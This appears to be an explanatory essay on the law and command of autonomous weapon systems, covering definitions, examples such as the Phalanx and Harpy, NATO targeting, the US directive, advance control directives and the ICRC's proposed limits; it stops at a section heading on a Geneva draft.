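# Commander training, knowledge of system limits, and self-restraint as conditions for the lawful use of autonomous weapons

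## The weapons, the people who decide, and the law that binds them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A person decides whether to use it, where and for how long, but does not choose the particular missile, radar or tank it will hit. Navies have relied on guns of this kind since about 1980, mostly against incoming missiles. Since 2014, governments have debated in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons, whether such systems need their own rules.

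The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, noted in March that those governments have no agreed definition. But the definitions in use are similar. The one given above is nearly the same as those in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of war.

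The disagreements are over borderline cases such as mines. The ICRC counts a mine as a crude autonomous weapon because someone lays it and a passing vehicle or person later sets it off. The US directive excludes mines. The international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also excludes them, because a mine merely reacts, without comparing anything.

### From activation to strike

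The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles in the last seconds of their flight. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once the crew has put it in automatic mode, its radar searches the air around the ship, and its computer calculates from the track of each detected object whether it threatens the ship. If so, the gun follows the object, fires, and checks by radar whether the target is destroyed. The crew gives no input during this sequence, though an operator can watch and stop it. Some doubt whether even this textbook case counts as an autonomous weapon. According to Sari, the United Kingdom suggested in 2018 that a Phalanx detects what its controller has specified but does not select targets by any reasoning of its own.

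The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. It is built to attack radars. Its users choose the area. After launch, its receiver picks up emissions from the ground, its software compares each one with a stored library of hostile radar signatures, and the weapon attacks a match without anyone confirming the choice. The users know that it will strike a radar, and roughly where, but they may not know which radar or exactly when. They are also some distance away, whereas a Phalanx crew is aboard the ship that the gun defends.

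Both weapons depend on automatic target recognition, software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". A sensor measures physical properties such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions. The software separates a possible object from the background (detection) and gives it a label (classification). The system then compares the result with a target profile, the general pattern of sensor data that triggers a strike, and the weapon fires if the match is good enough. Simple systems combine some of these steps. The Harpy, for example, looks up a signal and has no picture to interpret. The definition does not require artificial intelligence.

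The ICRC distinguishes the errors that can occur at each step. The profile may fit objects that are not lawful targets. The sensor may fail to measure the feature on which the profile depends. The software or the fuse may malfunction, or the munition may miss. Engineers express recognition errors as a detection rate (the share of real targets that the system recognises) and a false alarm rate (the share of other objects that it mistakes for targets). Both rates vary with operating conditions such as terrain, weather, sensor angle, clutter and enemy deception.

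### Piloted drones, guided missiles and targeting software

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose the target and order the strike. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one small Ukrainian or Russian strike drone typically has a crew of three to six. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

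In Ukraine, these drones now routinely use automatic target recognition. But CSIS judged that no army had yet fielded a drone that plans its route, navigates, finds its target and chooses how to strike it entirely on its own, though Russia's V2U came closest. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires far less, and a gun from 1980 already meets it.

Guided missiles are harder to classify. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or a "specific target group", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile that homes in on one known radar station is therefore semi-autonomous, while a Harpy sent to find any hostile radar in a district is autonomous. The classification depends on the weapon's settings as well as its hardware.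 Sari notes that the same homing missile becomes more autonomous if the user widens the release settings so that it may lock on to any member of a class within a search area.

Decision-support systems are software that recommends targets to people but does not itself apply force. The American Project Maven detects and labels objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to propose targets. With such tools, a person makes at least one decision between the output and the explosion, though that decision can involve little judgment. Sari accepts that some of them may reduce the operator's role to confirmation. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CSIS analysts want the American definition of autonomous weapons to cover any software that can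 select targets and direct force without an operator, whether or not it is inside a munition.

Militaries currently use autonomous weapons much more narrowly than the definition would allow. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships. Most of these systems operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception, and the ICRC treats their record as a warning.

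These habits may not last. The ICRC points to swarms, the spread of AI in targeting, and the development of "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions, which widen the range of targets and settings. Commentators most often cite a case from Libya in March 2020. A United Nations panel reported that Turkish Kargu-2 munitions were used there against retreating forces, and described a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari cautions that the report, even taken at face value, does not show that the munitions carried out the whole process of choosing a target on board.

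### Who decides what

In a modern Western military, one person seldom chooses a target alone. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's targeting process, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, first approves broad target sets, such as air defences or military supplies, and six phases follow.

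1. The joint force commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff study possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and propose a ranked list, which the commander approves or sends back.
3. Specialists match a weapon to each target and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to the air, land, sea or special forces.
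5. Those forces plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed into the next round.

The phases overlap in practice, and analysing a complicated target can take months. Ekelhof argues that most of the deciding happens well before anyone releases a weapon. She writes that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work.

With an autonomous weapon, the staff approve a category of target, an area and a period instead of a particular bridge or bunker. The weapon finds the individual object only in phase five. Sari compares the weapon's task to "dynamic targeting", the shortened procedure that NATO uses for targets that appear too late for the full cycle. Self-defence against a missile seconds from the ship allows no elaborate targeting process. For a Phalanx, people therefore make their decisions when they design it, write the standing orders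 and switch it to automatic.

Five roles matter here. The developer selects the sensors, builds the recognition software and turns a military requirement into a target profile. The legal reviewer judges whether the weapon can be used lawfully in the circumstances its makers and buyers expect. A senior commander authorises its use in an operation and sets the permitted class of target, the area and the rules of engagement. A tactical commander then activates it at a particular time and place, or orders someone to do so. The operator supervises the weapon and can intervene if its design, the communications link and the time available permit. Used alone, "commander" means the person who plans or decides on the use of the weapon and has authority over those who operate it. This may be the senior commander, the tactical commander or, quite often, both.

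Under the US Department of Defense's directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Each stage also includes a legal review. Supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that engage objects to defend bases, ships or vehicles are exempt from the senior approvals. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the requirements in cases of urgent military need.

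The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. These provisions date from January 2023. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

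The people in such a chain know different things. The developer understands the software but has never seen the area where it will operate. The tactical commander should know the area but may have learned about the software only from a manual and a course. The legal reviewer assesses the weapon for its expected uses, but the enemy has no reason to keep to the conditions the reviewer assumed.

### The rules

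International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how wars are fought. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts many of the rules as customary law, which arises from states' general practice and binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. Its own directive requires legal review and compliance with the law of war in any case.

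| Article | Duty | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (weapons review) | When developing or acquiring a new weapon, determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances | The state |
| 48, 51 and 52 (distinction) | Tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and never direct an attack at the civilian side | The parties to the conflict |
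| 51(4) (indiscriminate attacks) | Make no attack without a specific military objective as its aim, and none with a weapon that nobody can aim at one or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires | The parties to the conflict |
| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) (proportionality) | Launch no attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Those who plan or decide upon the attack |
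| 57(2)(a)(i) (target verification) | Do everything feasible to check that the target is a lawful one | Those who plan or decide upon the attack |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) (choice of means) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm | Those who plan or decide upon the attack |
| 57(2)(b) (cancellation) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the civilian harm would be excessive | Whoever is in a position to stop it |
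| 82 (legal advisers) | Have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary | The state |
| 83 (instruction) | Teach the law of war in military training, and see that those responsible for applying it know it fully | The state |
| 87 (commanders' duties) | Make sure subordinates know their legal obligations, prevent breaches, and where necessary suppress and report them | Commanders, whom the state must hold to it |

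An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships contribute by their nature. Other objects contribute only through their location, purpose or use, such as a civilian van that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The van stops being a target when that use stops. "Feasible" commonly means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Proportionality has no formula. It compares the civilian harm and military advantage that a commander could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome alone does not prove that the decision was wrong.

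These rules were not written with the Harpy in mind, and they are awkward to apply to it. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) write in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that those who set up and deploy an autonomous weapon will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the strike. Their report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute drew on a workshop with 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities.

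All the participants agreed that these weapons add to human decision-making about force rather than replace it, and it is well established that the law binds people, not machines. Lawyers disagree about whether the "specific military objective" that Article 51 requires can be a whole class of targets or must be one particular target. They also disagree about whether a commander can complete the checks required by Article 57 before activating the weapon.

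Articles 82, 83 and 87 get much less attention in the Geneva debate, although they deal with legal advice, instruction and a commander's duty to prevent and punish breaches. Article 83 requires instruction in the law, but not in how a weapon works, such as how a seeker head behaves in rain. An officer could meet this requirement in full and still not know what will trigger the weapon. Any duty to understand the weapon has to come from the rules on attack. The ICRC reads those rules to mean that activating an autonomous weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is already an indiscriminate attack.

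### Knowledge, restraint and the advance decision

If a weapon finds its own target, people have to make much of the judgement about lawfulness before it strikes. An advance decision is a commander's judgement, made before or at activation, that any strikes that follow will be lawful. One proposal is to record that judgement in an advance control directive, a written instruction in which the commander sets out what the system may and may not do and accepts responsibility for it.

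To make such a decision soundly, a commander would need to know, among other things, how the recognition software performs against these targets, in this terrain and against this enemy. Someone would first have to measure that performance and report it in a form an officer can use.

Knowing a weapon's limits is of little use if the commander will not act on that knowledge. Self-restraint means choosing to withhold an available weapon or limit its use because it might not perform lawfully, even when using it would help. For example, an officer might have a radar-seeking munition ready to launch and a civilian airport inside the search area. If nobody on the staff knows whether the airport's radar resembles anything in the munition's target library, restraint means not launching it, or shrinking the search area, even though the enemy's air defences will keep working.

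Operational pressure works against that choice, as time limits, danger, fatigue, orders and the demand for results push towards attack. One source of this pressure, Ekelhof writes, is that a force that starts a war with few prepared targets may use them up within days or weeks and then have to react to whatever appears. Official policy also leaves room for the pressure. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and it expressly rules out the reading that the safest course is never to engage. That definition is reasonable for an army, but it means that a person has to decide, under strain, how much doubt is acceptable.

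Even if the commander is well informed and willing to hold back, it is an open question whether a judgement made when the weapon is activated can fulfil the duties that the law places on those who attack, since the strike may come hours later against an object that nobody has looked at. It is also unclear whether anyone would be held responsible if that judgement proved wrong.

On one view, a commander's advance decision to use an autonomous weapon can be lawful if the commander is properly trained, understands the system's limits and is accountable for its use. The ICRC holds that such a decision can be lawful only within strict limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians. Others argue that no decision made beforehand, however careful, can replace human judgement at the moment of attack.

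## View one: a trained and accountable commander can decide lawfully in advance

On the first view, states need no new treaty to govern autonomous weapons, because the existing rules bind whoever decides to attack. A commander who knows how a weapon behaves, where it will operate and what else is there can judge before activation whether its strikes will be lawful. Commanders make similar judgements when they order an artillery barrage or launch a cruise missile. If the commander cannot make that judgement, the same rules forbid activating the weapon.

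### Lawful weapons and lawful uses

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, set out the legal argument in reply to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. They separate the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it inherently causes suffering that serves no military purpose, or if nobody could aim it or control its effects in any of the circumstances it is meant for. Their example is the Scud, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. It was lawful to use against troops in open desert but not against cities, because the missile could not reliably hit military targets there.

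By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus may be lawful against a tank formation in remote desert and unlawful on a road that both use. Its users must be able to confine it to the desert. Schmitt and Thurnher think users arguably also need to limit its operating time, since few places stay empty of civilians.

Many of the rules on attack require judgements of degree, such as how much civilian harm is excessive or how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that software was unlikely to make such judgements in the foreseeable future, but argued that people can make them in advance and express them as numbers. Suppose a commander decides that, during intense fighting, destroying one tank would justify the expected death of at most one civilian. Someone enters that limit, and the weapon estimates the likely civilian harm around each tank and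 does not fire if the estimate exceeds the limit. A person can also set a threshold for doubt. Sensor readings raise or lower the probability that an object is a lawful target, and the weapon fires only if that probability is above the threshold. If the preset values do not suit the battle and nobody can adjust them, the commander must not use the weapon.

Schmitt and Thurnher treat the order to launch as the decisive moment. The order's lawfulness depends on whether it was reasonable, given how much of its surroundings the weapon could assess, how accurately, and how fast those surroundings were changing. The longer the weapon has gone without human input, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not expect, and the less reasonable the launch becomes. For example, if planners chose a village road because it is empty on Tuesdays, their plan is out of date once the market moves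 to that day.

The duty to take precautions narrows the choice further. Attackers must use whatever sensors would help identify the target, including a separate reconnaissance drone if they can spare one. They may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job as well, with less civilian harm and no significant risk to its operator. Schmitt and Thurnher add that the autonomous weapon can also be the less harmful option, in which case a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

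The argument about thresholds is legally sound, but it depends on large assumptions about engineering. When its proponents wrote, nobody had developed software to weigh military advantage, and they treated fully autonomous weapons as still at the design stage. The estimate of civilian harm also depends on the weapon's sensors, and will leave out a family in the farmhouse beside the tank if the sensors cannot detect them.

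Wood (2026), who leads a research group on military ethics in Hamburg, makes a similar case for weapons that armies already have. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that distinction limits how people use weapons and does not ban weapons for being unable to tell targets apart. A bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. When regular armies fight each other and the target is equipment, distinction mostly means recognising objects. If an anti-tank weapon also reacts to bulldozers, the commander has to find out whether any are in the area and decide whether the enemy armour is important enough to justify the risk.

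Wood's main example is harder to accept. An enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, and it is important enough that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it mistakes mop handles for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that a commander who knows this can lawfully use the drone, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal, since attackers must minimise civilian harm.

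A critic could object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone selects and shoots the cleaner. Wood answers that only people attack; the drone carries out a process, and the person who sent it directed it at the command centre. This answer depends on treating the whole mission as one attack rather than each shot as a separate attack, which is a disputed reading. Someone who rejects that reading can still accept most of what Wood says about weapons that strike only warships or radars.

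Wood also relies on the rule that commanders are judged by the information reasonably available when they decided. The rule protects commanders who make an honest mistake, but it gives little protection to those who never sought that information. On this view, knowing the weapon's limits is part of deciding lawfully, and Wood expects users to know what a system does reliably, what it does poorly, and when its limits make it likely to strike something protected.

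### Trusting soldiers and trusting weapons

The American law professor Corn (2016) argues in *Autonomous weapons systems* that a soldier is in a sense already an autonomous weapon. No commander can be certain that a soldier will obey the law under fire, yet nobody thinks it unlawful to send soldiers into battle. In Corn's view, this is because training, discipline and responsible command give enough confidence that soldiers will comply, and testing should establish the same "compliance confidence" in a weapon.

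How much a weapon must be able to do depends on where people use it. Neither an anti-personnel mine nor a Phalanx can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, yet most states have banned the mine and hardly anyone objects to the Phalanx. Corn attributes this difference to circumstances, because anyone may step on a mine, but almost nothing except an attacking missile flies low and fast at a warship.

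Corn would demand more confidence in an autonomous weapon than in a soldier, for two reasons. First, flaws in a person's judgement can stay hidden until it is too late, as with Robert Bales, the US Army sergeant behind the 2012 massacre in Kandahar, whereas engineers can test and debug software. Second, a commander can keep training a soldier and setting an example, but neither affects software. Corn compares a commander who receives an autonomous weapon to one who receives a replacement fresh from basic training and must send him straight into combat, since both largely have to trust that others have done the preparation properly.

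Corn therefore sets three conditions for fielding such a weapon. The military must define precisely what the weapon is for and how the weapon will achieve it. The state must set a standard of compliance and refuse any weapon that falls short. The lawyers who review the weapon must understand its software well enough to question the engineers.

All this supports the first view less than it might seem to. Corn concludes that the decisive check moves from the field commander to the officials who approve and buy the weapon, and wants legal responsibility to move with it. That is hard to reconcile with Schmitt and Thurnher, who treat the launch order as decisive. The two positions differ partly because Corn is writing about future machines that reason somewhat as people do. With a Harpy, the commander's choice of area and time still matters greatly. But Corn's worry applies to any component the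 commander cannot inspect. If testing missed a fault in the recognition software, for example, the commander will not discover it by taking care at launch.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense directive turns much of this reasoning into instructions. It does not ban any type of weapon or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that this phrase had never appeared in the policy.

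The directive's central requirement is that designers build the weapon so that whoever commands or operates it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. It does not define "appropriate", which leaves room for a judgement made entirely in advance. On a ship facing a missile attack, that judgement could be the decision to switch the Phalanx to automatic.

The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The duty of care applies even to a commander who does not operate the weapon, and it is the closest the directive comes to requiring self-restraint. An officer who launches without knowing what the weapon might mistake for a target has arguably not taken appropriate care, but this is an interpretation, because the directive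 does not define that term either.

Testing must take place under realistic conditions, including possible enemy attempts to fool the system. The standard rises with the harm that an unintended strike could cause. There is no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, so officials decide case by case what is good enough.

Before fielding, reviewers must also confirm that adequate training, doctrine and procedures exist. The controls must make sense to a trained operator, show what the system is doing, and include clear steps for switching its functions on and off. These provisions ensure that training exists, but not that commanders learn from it.

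The last requirement is that the system finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. The 2012 version, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, covered only time. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other operational constraints. It sets no maximum time or area, so a commander could in principle choose an hour or a week.

The revision changed procedure more than substance. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken part in drone strikes, and urged the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. That criticism matters for the first view because the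 treaty rules on attack contain little about testing or training, and in the American case many of the details are in a document that the department can waive or rewrite.

In June 2026, the president ordered an update, which the law and policy site Just Security described as pending in July. The 90-day deadline passed in September, but no new text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to consult. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June that the president had also told the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI.

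The Pentagon is reorganising at the same time. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new manager's post for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone efforts. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the target date for the command to start work is 1 October 2027. Neither step appears to alter the directive's requirements. A single command could give units common doctrine and training, though it could equally concentrate the demand for quick results.

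Other documents take the same approach. The United States launched a non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train those who use military AI or approve its use to understand what it can and cannot do, so that they can judge its use in context and are less prone to automation bias. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote principles for using autonomous weapons in combat that keep responsibility with the human chain of command. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published them in 2021.

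### Writing the decision down

None of these documents requires commanders to record what they expected the weapon to do. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes such a record, called an advance control directive. Devitt bases it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

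Devitt starts from the premise that machines and people work at different speeds. Nobody can follow a system that reacts in milliseconds, or stay alert while an undersea drone does nothing for days, but people can think carefully beforehand. Devitt claims that any justified use of a weapon ought to have a directive, not that having one makes the use justified.

The commander in charge of the system prepares and signs the directive. Legal advisers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and operations staff help work out the scenarios. More senior commanders need a summary of the main decision points and limits, and Devitt suggests that they should generally accept ultimate responsibility for deployment. Devitt considers sharing responsibility across the team but prefers to tie it to specific people, so that the chain from machine to human stays clear.

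The signature is meaningful only if the commander meets certain conditions. A commander who signs under coercion, or whose staff supplied only the facts that favoured a launch, has not decided freely. Devitt also warns against treating the form as a box to tick. The commander must be able to reason about hypothetical situations and probabilities, and to trace how one action by people or machines leads to another. The commander must also know the system's logic and what makes it halt, and be able to instruct it and interpret its reports.

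Devitt thinks self-control matters less here than in ordinary command because the planning is unhurried. That is plausible for drafting the directive, but less plausible on the day of the operation, when an officer may have a signed directive but face weather just outside its limits.

The team rehearses in simulation, at a speed people can follow. It slows down a fast system so the commander can examine each choice, and speeds up a slow one so rare events come close together. It then makes conditions worse, for example with a war-gaming tool Devitt describes that makes sensor readings inaccurate and delays or corrupts messages. The commander adjusts the limits in response and checks that the system has received its orders and interprets them properly. When contact resumes after the mission, the system supplies its records for review, and the lessons go into the next directive.

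Devitt lists nine kinds of content. The entries below, including the figures, are an invented example. In the example, two countries are at war, and an uncrewed patrol boat is to guard the approach to a strait while the enemy jams its radio link.

| Content | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Radar, infrared camera, radio receiver and four anti-ship missiles; poor at recognising ships seen from the front |
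| Operating context | A box of open sea, 20 by 30 kilometres, outside the shipping lanes; no fog, waves under two metres |
| Mission and parameters | May strike one class of enemy missile corvette, if both its radar signal and its infrared outline match; no strike with another vessel within two kilometres; authority ends after 12 hours |
| Legal framework | Law of armed conflict at sea, national rules of engagement, written advice from the legal adviser |
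| Goals and risk preferences | Keep corvettes out of the strait, but let one through rather than risk hitting a civilian ship |
| Responsibility | Manufacturer for the software performing as certified; commander for the targets, area and launch; watch officer for recalling the boat if the link permits |
| Safety | Hold fire and return if a sensor fails, fog forms or the boat is unsure of its position |
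| Damage and recovery | Disable the missiles and transmit a location |
| Records | Keep all sensor data and log every decision to fire or hold |

A directive should also cover harm by inaction. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel near a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. Should the vessel help if doing so would reveal its position? In the example above, the commander could require the boat to break off its patrol when it picks up a distress call, report the location and stay nearby. The commander could instead give the patrol priority, but would have to put that decision in writing and answer for it.

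Suppose a corvette enters the box and lowers its flag to surrender. The table has no entry for flags. The ship's radar is still on, its outline matches, and no other vessel is near, so the boat fires. A careful team would have planned for surrender but would probably have missed some other situation.

Devitt takes this objection seriously and supplies some of the best evidence for it. The nineteenth-century Prussian general Moltke wrote that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green in the Falklands War, a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Devitt also cites extensive evidence that the medical precedent, advance care directives, fails to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens.

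Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient or a soldier, can be limited to a few functions whose results the commander finds acceptable. The directive has to cover only those functions, not everything that could happen in the war, and the machine will not depart from what the directive authorizes. If the machine must also hold fire in any situation the directive does not cover, most surprises will end without a strike.

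That works only when the system can detect that something is not on the list. The patrol boat can detect fog and turn back, but it cannot detect the surrender because everything it measures matches the directive. Devitt concedes that it can be very hard to know in advance when a system is behaving in an untrustworthy way, and leaves open whether these systems can be predictable enough. The answer is therefore most convincing where very little unexpected can happen and the sensors measure the features that make a target lawful, as with missile defence at sea. In a port or a town, a weapon could follow a thorough, honestly signed directive and still carry out an unlawful strike.

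## View two: advance decisions are lawful only inside fixed limits on use

People who hold the second view would keep autonomous weapons out of busy ports and towns, even when the commander's directive is thorough. They accept that a commander can judge an attack before it happens, and they also want commanders trained, but they doubt that training or good intentions will let a person foresee everything an autonomous weapon might hit among civilians. They therefore want binding international rules that confine these weapons to places and tasks where foresight is possible. The ICRC, the best-known advocate of this position, has called for such rules since 2021.

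### How limits help a commander foresee

The users of an autonomous weapon do not choose each target, so the ICRC concludes that they must satisfy themselves when they activate it that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for any change in circumstances they could reasonably foresee. This reasoning treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation, which some lawyers dispute.

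Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to hunt enemy supply trucks in a farming district for a day. The commander's staff would need to know whether farmers drive similar trucks, whether the enemy has returned any of its trucks to their civilian owners, who else might be aboard, and how traffic changes in the evening. Now suppose another commander sends the same munition against one model of self-propelled gun, for half an hour, with a single shot, in a forest that civilians have left. Most of those questions no longer arise, so the second commander has far less to foresee than the first, even if no better trained.

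The ICRC's position paper, published in October 2025 and updated that December, proposes banning two types of autonomous weapons and restricting all others.

| Proposed rule | What the commander no longer has to foresee |
|---|---|
| Ban weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot understand, predict and explain | Surprises from the weapon itself |
| Ban weapons that target people directly | Whether each person who might trigger a strike is a lawful target |
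| Allow only military objectives by nature as targets | Whether an object will still be in military use when the weapon finds it |
| Limit duration and area | Changes late in the operation, or far from where the staff have looked |
| Limit the number of engagements | Whether the later strikes will still be worth the harm they cause |
| Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Which bystanders a strike might harm |
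| Let a person supervise, intervene and deactivate as far as feasible; otherwise fit a self-destruct or neutralising mechanism | Some of what the commander missed, because someone or something can still stop the weapon |

The ICRC argues that activating a weapon that its user cannot predict amounts to firing blind. It worries most about software that keeps learning after launch, and about swarms whose behaviour engineers can describe only in probabilities. Users need to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains and how the enemy might fool the weapon, just as someone who fires a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can block the laser.

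The ICRC also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely to be unpredictable, but its reasoning does not support so broad a claim. Recognition software can learn from examples before deployment and then stay fixed during use, though it may be hard to explain.

The ban on targeting people reflects how quickly a person's legal status can change, for instance when a soldier surrenders. Status can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals rifles from an army base becomes a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. The ICRC doubts that a target profile could capture such differences.

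Military objectives by nature are easier for software to identify. A tank, unlike a requisitioned van, remains military throughout the operation. Such objects also tend to look or sound different from civilian ones. In the ICRC's example, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile for an enemy submarine, but the trucks of fleeing civilians could easily match a profile for army utility trucks. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature makes the software's task easier but does not guarantee that it will recognise a tank correctly.

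The limits on time, area and number also matter for proportionality, because the military value of identical targets can change with timing. Destroying a radar before an air raid may save several aircraft, while destroying one of the same model after the raid may achieve little. The ICRC would let a commander assess several strikes together if they serve one finite attack, such as an attack on a single air-defence system. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification. Proportionality is even harder to assess in cities, where a strike can damage water or power supplies that people far away depend on.

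The limits include supervision because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. The ICRC therefore holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. On that reading, even an excellent advance control directive meets only part of the duty. The weapon's speed also does not excuse its user if a feasible alternative would have left time to stop a mistaken strike.

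The package seldom specifies how strict its limits should be, and it sets no maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. By contrast, the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts a munition from its ban only if, among other conditions, it has fewer than ten submunitions and each is designed to detect and engage a single target object. Without such figures, the package's limits on time and area would resemble the US Department of Defense's existing requirement that a system stay within the time and area its commander intended. The ICRC's rules on target types and the presence of civilians would constrain a commander much more.

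### Combining several kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, addresses the same problem from the perspective of military practice. It groups controls by what they act on. An army can restrict the weapon's permitted targets and running time, and use fail-safe mechanisms. It can control the surroundings, for example with barriers or an exclusion zone. It can also have a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

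The study recommends combining these controls according to the circumstances. A supervisor may react too slowly or trust the machine too much, and people may wander into an area that was empty at launch. A ship's Phalanx gun has all three controls at sea: a target profile based on fast incoming objects, surroundings with few bystanders, and a crew member who can switch it off. Moving the gun to a crowded harbour would weaken the second control without any change to the machine.

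A follow-up SIPRI study in 2021 examined the type and degree of human involvement that the law requires, in terms of who must do what, when, where and how. This breakdown is more useful than asking whether a human is "in the loop", because a supervisor with two seconds to press a stop button is formally in control but can do very little. Several people also share the work of targeting, so a state could formally meet every requirement while the person who activates the weapon knows the least about it.

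### Why good practice might not be enough

Most armies already keep roughly within the ICRC's limits, but the ICRC wants those limits to be binding, partly because military practice is changing. States also disagree about which limits existing law implies, so two commanders could follow different rules in good faith. National weapons reviews cannot settle that disagreement, because each state conducts its own.

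A fixed rule could also help a commander who has doubts but is under pressure to launch, because it is easier to refuse by citing a treaty than by arguing that the software might confuse two kinds of truck. This may be the best argument for the second view, though the ICRC gives it little attention.

The history of mines supports the ICRC only in part. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. In 1996 they tightened their rules on landmines, requiring fencing, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. These limits on use resemble those the ICRC now proposes. The following year most states decided that such limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines and adopted a ban. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal under restrictions.

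The ICRC's proposal makes the same division. It would ban weapons that target people and restrict weapons that target objects. But someone who thinks limits on use will not hold can cite the same history.

The ICRC's preferred precedents are the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had fielded the weapons. These precedents fit autonomous weapons that target people better than they fit the Phalanx or the Harpy, which armed forces have used for decades.

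### What the Geneva draft said

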